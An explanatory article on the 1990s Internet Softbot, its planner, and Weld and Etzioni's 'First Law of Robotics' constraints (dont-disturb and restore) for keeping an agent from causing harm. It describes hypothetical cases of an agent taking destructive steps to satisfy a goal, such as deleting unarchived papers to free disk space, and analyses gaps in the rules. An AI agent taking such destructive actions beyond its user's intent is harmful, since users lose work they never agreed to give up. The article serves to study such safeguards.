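# The Internet Softbot and the "First Law of Robotics" paper (1994)

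## What the Internet Softbot was and how a planner works

The Internet Softbot was a research program that carried out people's requests by running Unix commands and querying Internet services. Oren Etzioni, Daniel Weld and their students built it at the University of Washington in the early 1990s. "Softbot" is short for "software robot". A user stated what they wanted, such as a document sent to a colleague or a notice when someone logged in, and the program worked out which commands would achieve it, ran them, and tried another approach when one failed. Its builders also worried about what such a program might destroy while following an order, and *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposed rules to prevent it.

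### Origins

Etzioni joined the university in February 1991 and started the project that autumn. The first working softbot, Rodney, dealt only with Unix, the operating system on the department's machines. *Building Softbots for UNIX*, a report that Etzioni, Lesh and Segal began to circulate in November 1992, gives examples of its work. Rodney could watch a bulletin board and display any post containing the word "bicycle". It could also keep every file in a shared directory readable by the whole group, or compress at midnight all files over 10 megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week.

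The group then gave the program a stronger planner and a graphical interface, and extended it from Unix to the Internet. Etzioni and Weld presented the result in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (*Communications of the ACM*, July 1994). They thanked ten "co-softboticists", including Keith Golden, who built the new planner with them.

University of Washington Magazine's *UW computer scientists work to make computers smarter* describes a demonstration in which Etzioni gave Rodney the name of a man, said he was a university professor, and asked for his office telephone number. Rodney searched a bibliographic database, found papers the man had published at the University of Maryland, and used that to find his e-mail address and then the number, all in less than a minute. Etzioni conceded that a skilled human could have done it a little faster, but said the point was not having to do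 it. The program was still a prototype, and about a year later its builders admitted that it rarely ran for more than a few days before it needed a reboot.

### Commands as hands and eyes

The comparison with a robot was meant fairly literally. A robot has effectors, such as wheels and arms, to change its surroundings, and sensors, such as a camera, to gather information. *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1995) describes software commands as the softbot's effectors and sensors.

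The effectors included `ftp`, which copied files between machines, `telnet`, which opened a session on a remote machine, `mail`, the printing command `lpr`, and many commands for moving and altering files. The sensors included `ls`, which lists the files in a directory. Another sensor, `finger`, showed who was logged in on another system or gave details about one user, as *A Primer On Internet and TCP/IP Tools* (Kessler and Shepard, 1994) explains. `netfind` looked up a person's e-mail address from a name and a city or institution. `archie` searched an index of files on public ftp sites, and `gopher` offered documents and databases through menus. Users could send the softbot requests through interfaces that included e-mail and Mosaic, an early graphical Web browser.

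### Why software and not a robot

Etzioni began the softbot project in response to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who built mobile robots that reacted to their surroundings without elaborate internal reasoning. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks argued that the standard design of computers had pushed artificial intelligence in particular directions, and that intelligence in biological systems is completely different. Etzioni, in *From AI Methodology to Internet Startup*, recalls Brooks as advocating physical robots as the sole basis for AI research, and says he launched the softbots "as a complementary testbed". The first softbot, Rodney, was probably named after Brooks.

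Brooks and Etzioni both wanted complete agents in real environments, not programs that stacked imaginary blocks, but they disagreed about whether the environment had to be physical. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Etzioni argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and proposed operating systems and databases as an alternative. Software experiments require less money, effort and expertise than robot experiments, and other laboratories can copy a program far more easily than a machine. A softbot's designer can also skip problems such as handling noisy sensors or representing liquids.

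A simulated world has these conveniences too, but the objection to simulation was that its designer decides in advance what can go wrong. The University of Washington's file system was not built for planning experiments, and people depended on it for their work. An agent that could handle it would have shown that it could operate in a real environment, and might also be useful.

Etzioni's argument is weakest where he calls the problems that software lets a researcher avoid "peripheral". Brooks thought perception and movement were close to the core of intelligence, and anyone who agrees will think a softbot skips the main question. Etzioni's argument works best as a defence of one research programme, the study of planning and reasoning under realistic conditions. It held up well as that narrower defence, because Unix soon exposed problems that the planners of the day could not handle.

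### How a planner works

A planner is the part of an agent that searches for a set of actions to achieve a goal. It needs descriptions of the current state of the world, the goal, and each available action. An action's description, called an *action schema*, lists its *preconditions*, which must hold before the action can run, and its *effects*, or what the action changes or reveals.

Take a small task. A user wants a paper copy of a file that is stored in compressed form. There are two printers, Oak and Elm, and Oak is jammed. Three simplified schemas are enough:

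| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Print a file on a printer (`lpr`) | The file is uncompressed; the printer works | A paper copy exists |
| Uncompress a file (`uncompress`) | The file is compressed | The file is uncompressed |
| Compress a file (`compress`) | The file is uncompressed | The file is compressed |

Real schemas were more detailed. Even `wc`, a command that counts the words in a file, has six preconditions in Rodney's description, including that the file is readable and that the softbot is working in the file's directory.

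The *goal* is the condition the user wants to be true, in this case that a paper copy exists. The planner starts with an empty plan and works backwards from the goal.

1. It looks for an action with the effect "a paper copy exists". Only printing has it, so the planner adds a print step and picks a printer, say Oak.
2. The preconditions of that step now become *subgoals*: the file must be uncompressed, and Oak must work.
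3. Oak is jammed, and no available action repairs a printer. The planner therefore *backtracks*: it abandons its most recent choice that still has an untried alternative, and substitutes Elm. Elm works already, so nothing more is needed on that side.
4. The file is still compressed. The `uncompress` action has the right effect, so the planner adds it. Its own precondition, that the file is compressed, is true at the start.
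5. No subgoal remains open. The *plan* is to uncompress the file and then print it on Elm.

The planner found the printing step first, although that step will run last. Working backwards leaves it fewer sequences to examine. A planner that searches forwards from the present state has to consider every command that could run at each step, and most of them have nothing to do with printing. If forty commands are possible at each of three steps, there are 64,000 sequences, even before choosing which file each command should act on. If only two commands at each step have an effect the goal requires, a backward search has eight sequences to examine.

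Steps can also interfere with one another. Suppose the user wants a paper copy and also wants the file left compressed. The file is already compressed, but the `uncompress` step will undo that, so the planner has to add a `compress` step. That step must not run between uncompressing and printing, or the printer will receive a compressed file. Planners of the softbot's family handle this by recording which step supplies each condition and which later step relies on it. Any other step that could undo the condition between those two is called a *threat*, and a common remedy is to move it outside that interval. Here `compress` goes after printing. The planner fixes the order of two steps only when it has a reason like this, so that it doesn't commit early to an order it would later have to undo.

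Etzioni and Weld point out that modern planning algorithms have been proven *sound*, meaning that any plan they produce will achieve the goal, and *complete*, meaning that they will find a plan if one exists. The proofs depend on assumptions that cause problems for an agent on the Internet.

### The classical assumptions

According to Weld and Etzioni, classical planning assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state of the world, and that nothing except the agent changes the world. It also assumes that each action is a single indivisible event with entirely predictable effects.

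Complete information lets a planner use a shortcut called the *closed-world assumption*, in which it treats any fact missing from its database as false. In a toy world of three blocks, for example, if the database does not mention a block on the table, the planner concludes that there is not one. This is harmless when a researcher has entered every fact about that world.

A classical planner assumes that anything missing from its database is false, which can cause errors on a real computer. Suppose the softbot's database has no entry on whether the user's file is compressed. A classical planner would conclude that it is not, skip the `uncompress` step, and send gibberish to the printer if the file was in fact compressed. If told to print every file in a directory, it would print the files in its database and stop, unable to tell whether there were others. No agent could have a complete database,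 since, as Etzioni and colleagues observe, none knows the names of all the files on all the machines on the Internet.

The softbot therefore needed a third truth value, "unknown", besides true and false, and it needed actions for finding things out. Rodney mixed planning with execution, running a command such as `ls` partway through planning and using the answer to continue. Writing a plan with a branch for every contingency is hopeless when nobody can list the contingencies. Etzioni and colleagues give the example of logging in to an unfamiliar machine and having to write down in advance the commands for exploring it. Guessing, and replanning if the guess turns out wrong, is reasonable for a file's access permissions but useless for finding out where a file is.

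The other assumptions are not much more realistic. The agent is not the only cause of change, because users log in and out and rename and delete files. A fact that was correct when the agent recorded it may therefore be wrong an hour later. Commands also sometimes fail because a network gateway is down.

The Internet Softbot's planner, XII ("eXecution and Incomplete Information"), dropped only some of the classical planning assumptions. In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) gave up complete knowledge and the closed-world assumption that depends on it. They replaced the closed-world assumption with a narrower device that records when the agent knows everything about one limited matter, such as the contents of a single directory. They still assumed that everything in the database is correct and that the world changes more slowly than XII plans and acts. To cope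 when these assumptions failed, the softbot gave its stored facts expiry times and recovered from errors when a fact proved wrong, a sensible engineering approach that no proof covers.

Running commands in the middle of planning also weakens the two guarantees. Etzioni and colleagues say it "plays havoc with these formal properties". Part of the reason is that a planner can backtrack freely only over choices it hasn't yet carried out. Once the agent has run `rm`, the Unix command that deletes a file, it can abandon the reasoning that led there, but the file is gone, and a goal that was achievable before may no longer be. Golden and colleagues concluded that the usual notion of completeness is not even well defined for such an agent. Weld and Etzioni nevertheless built their safety rules on the full classical list and left relaxing it for later.

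### The difference from a shell script

A Unix user who wants to print a compressed file can use a shell script instead of building a planner. A shell script is a short text file of commands that run in a fixed order. Here, the commands would uncompress the file and then send it to the printer. The script works as long as conditions are what its programmer expected. If the file is already uncompressed, or the usual printer is jammed, the script fails unless the programmer wrote a branch for that case.

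Etzioni and Weld wrote that "a softbot is worth a thousand shell scripts". With a planner, people describe what each command requires and does, and the program works out the order. It can use the same description of `uncompress` whether the goal is to print a file, mail it or search it for a word, and it can use a newly described command for every goal to which that command is relevant.

The slogan leaves out that somebody has to write the descriptions. Rodney had descriptions of more than forty commands. By 1995, the descriptions of commands and services, together with background facts and search hints, made up about 30 percent of the Internet Softbot's code, more than the planner did. A wrong description could cause errors in every plan that used it.

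The group still used some scripting, as in Rodney's procedure for printing a file. The procedure called on the planner to find out who the current user was and which printer that person preferred, but the remaining steps were fixed in advance. It ran `lpr`, then set up background checks that told the user if the printer ran out of paper or reported an error, and when the job was done. Etzioni and colleagues called this kind of action a partially specified plan, in which a person writes some of the steps and leaves the rest to the planner.

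## From a user's request to executed commands

Etzioni and Weld use the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University) to explain how the softbot worked. A human assistant would manage this without much thought, but a program has to settle many details. There may be several Mitchells at CMU, or none. The memos could be anywhere on the user's machines, and they could go by e-mail, by fax or to a printer at the other end. They may be confidential, and Mitchell may be out of town.

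### From the form to a goal

The softbot did not understand English, so the user filled in a form for sending documents. On this form a user could ask for all documents of some kind and exclude those containing a certain word, here "draft". The softbot then turned the completed form into a logical goal. In plainer notation than the original, it is:

> For every file *d*, if *d* is a memo, *d* is about the budget, and *d* does not contain the word "draft", then person 341 has received *d*.

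The user states a goal without specifying commands or a route to it, and the softbot works out how and when to achieve it. Etzioni and Weld call such an interface *goal oriented*, the first of their four design principles. The form also lets people use "every" and "not" without writing logic, which most would refuse to do.

"Person 341" is the softbot's internal label for Mitchell, whom it has not yet identified. The softbot must match the label to a real person before it can plan a delivery, so it runs commands while still translating the form.

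### Which Mitchell

The second principle is that the softbot should be *charitable*. It treats a request as a clue to what the user wants and doesn't expect a complete and correct specification.

The softbot should check whether a description is ambiguous before it asks the user for more detail. Etzioni and Weld reject the easy policy of asking whenever a request lacks a full name, because a surname alone is sometimes enough. If the user had written "Satyanarayanan", asking which one would probably just annoy them.

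The softbot can't tell from its own database whether CMU has only one Mitchell, because some may be missing from it. Instead, it runs `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, which returns the Mitchells there, and stores the answer. If there is only one, it carries on. If there are several, it asks the user to choose. The 1994 program was not sophisticated enough to guess from context, such as a message that one of the Mitchells had just sent the user.

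If the user leaves out "at CMU", the search could take a very long time, because no single command lists every Mitchell on the Internet. The third principle, that the softbot should be *balanced*, applies here. The softbot should weigh the effort of finding something out against the nuisance of asking the user. It estimates the effort its search plan would take before running it. If the estimate is high, it asks for Mitchell's workplace, city or field of interest. Etzioni and Weld do not explain how the softbot calculated this estimate or what threshold it used. They report that requests with some constraint worked best in practice, such as a request to watch for Etzioni on any computer-science machine at the university. Leaving the machine completely open risked an enormous search, and insisting on an exact machine led to constant questions.

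### Finding the address

To e-mail the memos, the softbot needs Mitchell's address. One way to get it is `netfind`, which the softbot's planner sees only through this action schema:

| Line of the schema | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(netfind ?person)` | The action looks up one person |
| *Preconditions* | |
| `(current.shell csh)` | The softbot is using the C shell, a Unix command interpreter |
| `(isa netfind.server ?server)` | There is a netfind server to query |
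| `(firstname ?person ?firstname)` | The softbot has the person's first name |
| `(lastname ?person ?lastname)` | It has their last name |
| `(or (person.city ?person ?keyword)` `(person.institution ?person ?keyword))` | It has their city or their institution, to use as a search keyword |
| *Effects* | |
| `(userid ?person !userid)` | It learns the person's user name |
| `(person.machine ?person !machine)` | It learns which machine they use |

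The planner fills in variables marked with a question mark before the command runs, while those marked with an exclamation mark get their values only from the command's output. The planner can build a plan around a user name it does not have yet, because the schema guarantees that `netfind` will supply one. A user name and a machine together make an e-mail address.

The request names Mitchell's institution. In another of Etzioni and Weld's examples, the softbot has to find David McAllester's address without being told where he works. The last precondition then becomes a subgoal, and the planner looks for any action that reveals a person's city or institution. It can search INSPEC, a bibliographic database, or run the text-searching command `grep` on locally stored bibliographies. A technical report by McAllester gives his institution, which the softbot passes to `netfind`. Nobody had to write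 a procedure connecting the two services, because the planner matches the schema that needs an institution with one that provides it.

This is how the softbot achieves the fourth principle, that the interface should be *integrated*. Users make requests in the same way for many separate services. They can also ask for things that no single service offers. For example, `ftp` can fetch a file, but it can't handle a request for "all of Ginsberg's technical reports that aren't already stored locally". The softbot works out which reports are missing and issues an `ftp` command for each.

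Once it has an address, the softbot can send the memos, a stage Etzioni and Weld describe less precisely. They note that a memo with figures should be sent as PostScript, a print-ready format, rather than LaTeX source. They also say the softbot must deliver the memos to Mitchell securely if they are confidential and promptly if he is away, but they don't describe a run in which it did either.

### Changing the world and observing it

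`netfind` reveals an address without changing anything, while `mv` renames or moves a file. A classical planner never has to look anything up, so it doesn't need to distinguish these two kinds of effect. The difference is important for a softbot, as Etzioni and colleagues show with a request to find a file named `core-dump`. (Unix writes a core dump when a program crashes, and people often delete these files to save space.) The natural way to express the goal is that some file has the name `core-dump`. A planner could achieve this by renaming `paper.tex`, which may be somebody's unfinished article, to `core-dump`. If the user then has the file deleted, the article is lost.

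The planner made no logical error in this example, since it found a one-step way to produce the state the goal described. The fault is in the goal, which does not distinguish finding such a file from creating one.

The group's action language, UWL, makes that distinction in two places. In an action schema, each effect carries a label. A *cause* effect changes the world, and an *observe* effect changes only the agent's information about it. Each goal or precondition also carries one of three labels:

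- *Satisfy* lets the planner make the condition true by any means.
- *Find-out* requires it to determine whether the condition is true without changing it, so the planner normally uses only observe effects.
- *Hands-off* forbids any change to the condition.

With the label *find-out*, renaming `paper.tex` no longer counts as a solution. The description of `wc`, the word-counting command, uses both *satisfy* and *find-out*. Rodney may make a file readable or switch to its directory to count its words, because those two preconditions are labeled *satisfy*. The file's name and location are labeled *find-out*, so Rodney may not change them.

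The budget request would have a similar loophole if the planner could satisfy it by any means. If the softbot inserted the word "draft" into every memo, no memo would meet the description, so the goal would be true although Mitchell had received nothing. The softbot must use the conditions that pick out the memos to search for them, and must not change whether a memo meets those conditions.

The labels help only if the person writing a new schema uses them correctly. For each precondition, that person had to decide whether the softbot could change the world to meet it, and a wrong choice would allow this kind of mistake again. *Hands-off* goals are more general. A user could forbid Rodney to delete any file, whatever else it was doing. These goals were a forerunner of the dont-disturb constraint in *The First Law of Robotics*.

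### Planning and running commands by turns

Rodney's planner starts each round of its search by choosing whether to run any step already in the plan. If it runs none, it picks an open subgoal and works on it in the usual way.

If a step's command fails, the planner backtracks. If it succeeds and supplies what the plan needed, Rodney updates its database and removes the step. If the output contains several candidates, as when `ls` lists many files, the planner treats each as an alternative it can return to. A command can also succeed without helping. For example, if the goal is to be in the root directory, the top of the file system, Rodney may check whether it is already there. If it isn't, Rodney has to try something else.

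XII worked in a similar way. Etzioni and Weld describe how it handled a request for all of the researcher Kambhampati's technical reports that the user did not already have. XII first ran commands to locate Kambhampati's machine, then connected to it to see which reports were available, and checked which of them the user already had. It planned the individual `ftp` transfers only after these steps, because until then it had no list of files to transfer.

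Running commands during planning also undermines the magazine article's statement that planners are provably complete. Etzioni and Weld admitted the problem that same month, July 1994, in the XII paper they wrote with Golden. They illustrate it with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man must open one of two doors and dies if he picks the wrong one. Opening the right door is a winning plan, so a complete planner would have to find it, but the man can't learn what is behind a door without opening it.

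Rodney used a simplified version of SNLP, a sound and complete planner, but it always followed one line of search until that line failed. It could therefore search one path forever and miss a plan that existed on another. The magazine's statement is accurate about algorithms like SNLP, but a reader would naturally have applied it to the softbot, and the technical papers don't support that reading.

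### Knowing that a list is complete

To send *all* the budget memos, the softbot has to confirm that it has found them all. A planner can sometimes avoid this step. For example, the single command `chmod g+r *` lets a group read every file in a directory, without the planner needing a list of the files. No such command exists for mailing the memos, so the softbot has to list them first.

XII uses local closed-world information (LCW) for this. The command `ls -a` lists every file in a directory. Suppose it returns `paper.tex` and `proofs.tex` for the directory `/tex`. XII records that these two files are in `/tex`, but it can also conclude that no other file is. It could never store that conclusion as separate facts, because there is no end to the names of files that are *not* in `/tex`. Instead it adds one statement to a second database:

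> LCW(parent.dir(*f*, /tex))

This means that the main database records every file that is in `/tex`. When XII needs to know whether `notes.tex` is in `/tex`, it first looks in the main database and uses the entry if it finds one. If there is no entry, it checks for an LCW statement that covers the question. The answer is "false" if such a statement exists and "unknown" otherwise.

XII derived these statements from the effects in the schema and from rules such as the rule that a file has only one word count, so people writing schemas did not have to work them out. It could also combine the statements. If it had LCW on the files in `/tex` and on the files that Smith owned, it could list all of Smith's files in `/tex` without running a command. In the Mitchell example, the softbot recorded after running `finger` that it had found all the Mitchells at CMU, so it could skip the command next time.

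The softbot can also lose this knowledge. Golden and colleagues describe two ways:

- An action can make a fact unknown. If XII has the lengths of all the files in `/papers` and then compresses one of them, it no longer has that file's length, so its information about the lengths is no longer complete.
- An action can add something new. If XII moves a file of unknown length into `/papers`, the list of lengths again has a gap.

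Moving a file *out* of `/papers` preserves LCW, because XII still has the lengths of the remaining files. If a planned step would destroy LCW that a later step needs, XII can reorder the steps or add one that measures the new file.

All of this depends on the schema correctly marking a command's output as exhaustive. That is a safe assumption for `ls -a` but less safe for `finger`. If a Mitchell worked at CMU but had no entry in the directory `finger` consulted, the softbot would wrongly conclude that he did not exist.

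### Avoiding repeated searches

LCW also lets the softbot stop searching. Golden and colleagues give the example of a search for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. The softbot queries the airline and finds no such fare. Unless it can determine that the airline's answer covers all Alaska flights, it will backtrack and try travel agents, possibly contacting the same agent several times because that agent is listed in several directories. The planner may have several ways to meet each query's preconditions, so the wasted work can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

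Once XII has LCW on a goal, it therefore doesn't plan or run any further observations for that goal. It checks for LCW when it lists the ways to achieve a goal and again just before it runs a command. It also checks in between, because a command run for one purpose may have provided information needed for another.

Golden and colleagues tested this by giving a Unix softbot two sets of problems, with LCW and without it. The tasks were moving files and simple file searches, such as finding a file with more than 5,000 words that contains "theorem". The softbot started each experiment with empty databases but kept what it learned from one problem to the next. It had 100 seconds of processor time for each problem.

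| Problems | LCW | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 solvable | With | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| | Without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14, all solvable | With | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| | Without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

On the first set, the softbot without LCW ran about thirteen times as many commands and took about nine times as long. These figures understate the gap, because without LCW it ran out of time on eight of the 22 problems. With LCW it finished every problem in both sets, either by solving it or by establishing that it had no solution. Without LCW it kept searching for a file that was not there. In a typical file search, it ran `ls` sixteen times and `pwd`, which reports the current directory, six times more than necessary.

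The benefit was much smaller on the second set, where the softbot timed out on one problem without LCW. If that problem took 100 of the 160 seconds, the other thirteen took about 60 seconds in total, while all fourteen took 94 seconds with LCW. LCW may therefore have saved little or no time on easier problems, although it reduced the number of commands. This is plausible because maintaining the LCW records added as much as 15 percent to the time spent on each plan the softbot examined. The main benefit seems to be that the softbot can give up early on a search that won't succeed.

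Etzioni, Golden and Weld (1997) report a larger effect in *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning*, where LCW cut the number of actions the softbot executed by a factor of one hundred. Their method was sound but incomplete, meaning it drew no false conclusions from correct information but missed some true ones. They found that it made over 99 percent of the inferences they wanted. A missed inference does little harm here, because the softbot treats the fact as unknown and looks it up again. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, by Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, later presented a method that is both sound and complete.

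The 1994 test is good evidence that LCW prevents wasted commands in a file system, but much weaker evidence about requests like the one for Mitchell. `ls` returns a complete listing at once, whereas an Internet service may be slow, out of date or unavailable, and may cover only some of the people or documents it appears to cover. The test problems also didn't require the softbot to work out whom a user meant, or to choose between searching and asking. Golden and colleagues wrote that "much more experimentation is necessary".

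The test also doesn't show how much the planner depended on human help. In the magazine article, Etzioni and Weld wrote that they had "not found efficiency to be a problem in practice", and mentioned that the planner accepted hints about which options to prefer. Less than a year later, they acknowledged that the softbot needed "extensive, hand-coded, search control rules" for ordinary tasks such as monitoring events and locating files. Shaked and Weld (2003) wrote in *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information* that planners like the softbot's had had "limited success" because they did not scale well and needed rules written for each domain.

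## Stopping the agent from doing damage: the two constraints

Suppose a user tells the softbot to reduce disk utilization below 90 percent. Deleting files is a quick way to do it, but the user hasn't specified which files matter. The softbot might delete the LaTeX sources of papers that aren't backed up on tape. Etzioni and Weld point out that a sound planner doesn't prevent this, because many plans achieve the same goal with very different side effects, meaning changes that aren't part of the goal. They thought the softbot's ability to plan was the greatest danger, and they compared it to a table saw, which can cut through a tendon as well as wood.

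Weld and Etzioni's second example is a construction robot ordered to fill a pothole. It fills the hole but leaves its steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In both examples, the agent obeys its orders but leaves its user worse off than if it had refused.

### Asimov's First Law and the four questions

The title *The First Law of Robotics* comes from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. According to Clarke, Asimov formulated three laws for his robots in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell, and they first appeared in the story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

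Weld and Etzioni took from Asimov the idea that avoiding harm comes before obedience. They asked four questions about it:

- How can one define "harm" formally?
- How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an unmanageable amount of computation?
- What should it do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm?
- When should it stop a person from harming herself?

They worked out answers to the first three questions for two kinds of harm, and only sketched an answer to the last. They did not claim to have found the right formalization, and mainly wanted to persuade other researchers to work on the problem, because they expected society to reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe".

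### Three approaches they rejected

A *utility function* ranks states of the world from better to worse, so an agent could use one to represent that a full disk is bad and a lost thesis is much worse. Weld and Etzioni accepted that utility functions can express more than their own constraints can, but objected to the computation they require. An ordinary planner stops at the first plan that achieves the goal, but a planner with a utility function looks for the best plan, and in the worst case it has to examine every one. Weld and Etzioni preferred an agent that accepts any plan that achieves the goal and violates no constraint.

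That choice prevents the agent from weighing one harm against another. If it may not delete unarchived files, it can't delete even a trivial one to clear a full disk that is stopping a whole department from working. Weld and Etzioni listed such trade-offs among their open questions.

Weld and Etzioni also considered describing harm in a general logic of time and making the agent prove each action harmless before running it. They called this elegant but computationally intractable. Existing planners could accept goals about periods of time, but they seemed too slow.

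Researchers who favored reactive agents, as Brooks did, might instead design an agent's reactions so that it behaves safely without reasoning about harm. Weld and Etzioni replied that the designer would have to repeat this work for every goal a general-purpose agent might receive and for every user with a different notion of harm. This is a good argument for stating the rules separately from the agent's program, though someone still has to write them.

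### The dont-disturb constraint

A *dont-disturb* constraint names a condition that the agent may never newly violate, even if it must refuse an order. The main example is a backup rule:

> dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and *f* stands for anything. In words, each thing must be on tape or still be a file on the disk.

The formal definition needs a little notation. *C* is the condition, and θ is a substitution that replaces its variables with particular objects, so *C*θ might be the backup rule applied to `paper.tex`. *W*₀ describes the world before the plan starts, and *W*ⱼ describes it after action number *j*. The symbol ⊨ means that a statement follows from a description. A sequence of actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every action *j* and every θ:

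> if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ

Every instance of the condition that is true at the start must therefore be true after each action. Here is what the backup rule allows for four files:

| Situation at the start | Is the rule true of the file? | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| `paper.tex` is on disk only | Yes | Delete it only after archiving it |
| `thesis.tex` is on disk and on tape | Yes | Delete either copy, but not both |
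| `old.tex` is on tape only | Yes | Erase the tape copy only if the file is back on disk |
| `scratch` does not exist yet | No | Create it and delete it freely |

Under this definition, the agent doesn't have to fix violations that already exist when the order arrives. In Weld and Etzioni's example, Gore's files must be protected from other readers. If others can already read Gore's `.plan` file, the agent doesn't have to protect it. The backup rule would be absurd without this allowance, because every printer and every unused file name already violates it.

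An agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, because everything true at the start remains true. Any set of these constraints is therefore consistent, no matter how many people contribute to it. More common rules, which require a condition to hold over some period, can contradict one another, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether they do.

Like `scratch`, any file that the agent creates during a plan has no protection until the next order sets a new starting point. This is convenient for temporary files. But if one order asks the softbot to write a report and then free some disk space, the backup rule permits it to delete the new report unless the goal itself prevents this. Weld and Etzioni's informal version, that none of the actions may make *C* false, would forbid the deletion, so it is stricter than their formal one.

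The backup rule also protects files only in the ways it spells out. Emptying `paper.tex` would free disk space and leave a file of that name, so the rule would permit it. The rule would also permit deleting the file if there were a tape copy from last year, even if the author had rewritten the paper since. A careful rule-writer could close both gaps, but only by anticipating them.

### A rule that contradicts itself

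Weld and Etzioni show how tolerant the definition is with the example dont-disturb(*P*(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". They say this constraint is legal and forbids the agent from changing the truth value of any instance of *P*.

The constraint dont-disturb(*P* ∧ ¬*P*) is legal, but by the formal definition it forbids nothing. No consistent description of the world implies both *P* and ¬*P*, so the definition's "if" part is never true and any plan complies. The claim that the constraint forbids any change to *P* holds only if one reads the conjuncts as separate constraints, dont-disturb(*P*) and dont-disturb(¬*P*).

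The planner's test supports the separate reading. It uses a function called `violation`, which returns the circumstances in which a given effect would break a given constraint, or "true" if the effect necessarily contradicts the constraint. Making *P* true and making *P* false both contradict "*P* and not-*P*", so the function should flag both. The planner then allows an effect that was already true at the start, so it forbids only real changes.

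The discrepancy also matters for ordinary rules. A rule might use the condition "*f* is a file and *f* is protected from other readers". If others can read the file at the start, the whole conjunction is already false, so the formal definition allows the agent to delete the file. When the conjuncts are treated separately, the agent must still keep the file, although it need not protect it. Most users would probably mean the separate reading.

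### The backup rule and `rm paper.tex`

The planner applies the test whenever it considers adding an action to a plan. In the disk-space example, it considers `rm paper.tex`, whose effect is that `paper.tex` is no longer a file. `violation` compares this effect with the backup rule and returns the condition under which the deletion would break the rule, "`paper.tex` is not on tape".

The planner now has four possible repairs:

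1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner may add it. `paper.tex` exists at the start, so this is not available.
2. **Confront.** Some effects happen only under a condition, and the planner can make that condition false before the action runs. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, a manual for a shared planning language, describe a briefcase that carries whatever is inside it. To leave a paycheck at home, one takes it out before moving the briefcase. `rm` deletes the file unconditionally, so there is nothing to confront.
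3. **Evade.** The planner can ensure that the circumstance `violation` returned will not hold after the action. Here `paper.tex` must be on tape once `rm` has run. `rm` doesn't write anything to tape, so the file must be there beforehand, and "`paper.tex` is on tape" becomes a new subgoal.
4. **Refuse.** The planner leaves the action out and backtracks to look for another way to achieve the goal.

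That leaves archiving `paper.tex` first or not deleting it. Archiving it afterwards would not work, because the file would be gone and the constraint must hold after every action. If the agent cannot write to tape, it can look for a different plan, such as compressing large files. It refuses the user's order only when no acceptable plan exists. This is more flexible than the *hands-off* goal in Rodney's language, which could forbid deletion altogether but could not make it depend on a backup.

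As Weld and Etzioni word it, disavowal is slightly too lenient. Suppose the agent copies `old.tex` from tape to disk, erases the tape copy, and then deletes the disk copy. Erasing the tape copy passes the test because the file is on disk at that moment. Deleting the disk copy passes because `old.tex` was not on disk at the start, so the deletion's effect was already true then. No copy remains, which the formal definition forbids. The planner should check whether the *protected condition* was already false at the start, rather than whether the effect was already true. Weld and Etzioni use this test in their algorithm for restore, so the fix is easy.

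A more serious limitation is that the test examines only the effects an action schema lists. Weld and Etzioni ban general background laws from which a planner could infer further effects, so whoever writes a schema must list every change the action makes. The Unix command `mv`, for example, can overwrite an existing file when it renames another. If its schema lists only the new name, the planner could destroy `paper.tex` without `violation` returning anything.

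### What a check costs

Each call to `violation` takes time at most proportional to *e* times *c*, written O(*ec*), where *e* is the number of elementary statements in the action's effects and *c* is the number in the constraint once it is in a standard form. `rm paper.tex` has one effect and the backup rule has two statements, so *ec* is 2. For an action with five effects and twenty rules of that size, the total would still be only 200.

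The repairs also take time. Refusing takes constant time, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state's description. Confronting takes time proportional to the size of the condition the planner must negate. Evading takes as long as working the requirement back through the action.

These figures cover detecting and handling one threat, not searching for a safe plan. Refusals remove options, which sometimes shortens the search, but they can also force the planner to search much deeper for a plan that breaks no rule, or to search forever. Evasion and confrontation add subgoals, each of which may need further actions. Safe planning remains a standard planning problem, as Weld and Etzioni say, but such problems can be very hard.

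When the planner adds an action before choosing its object, such as "delete some file", `violation` may rule out plans that would be safe. The remaining plans are still correct and safe, but the planner may miss a solution. Weld and Etzioni believed that avoiding this would take exponential time in the worst case.

In the magazine article, Etzioni and Weld call these safety ideas "preliminary and as yet unimplemented", and *The First Law of Robotics* reports no measurements. The file-search experiments with XII therefore did not measure how much safety checks would slow a softbot down or how often they would make it refuse.

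### The restore constraint

Some changes are acceptable as long as the agent reverses them. To search a compressed mail file, the softbot has to uncompress it. A dont-disturb constraint on compression would forbid that step, so Weld and Etzioni add a weaker constraint, *restore*:

> restore(compressed(*f*))

It applies only to *W*ₙ, the world after the last action. If *G* is the user's goal, a plan satisfies restore(*C*) when, for every θ:

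> if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ

Under restore, whatever was true at the start must be true again at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false. If the user asks for an uncompressed file, the agent should not compress it again. It also does not have to compress files that were already uncompressed when the user made the request, because neither restore nor dont-disturb requires the agent to clean up after anyone else.

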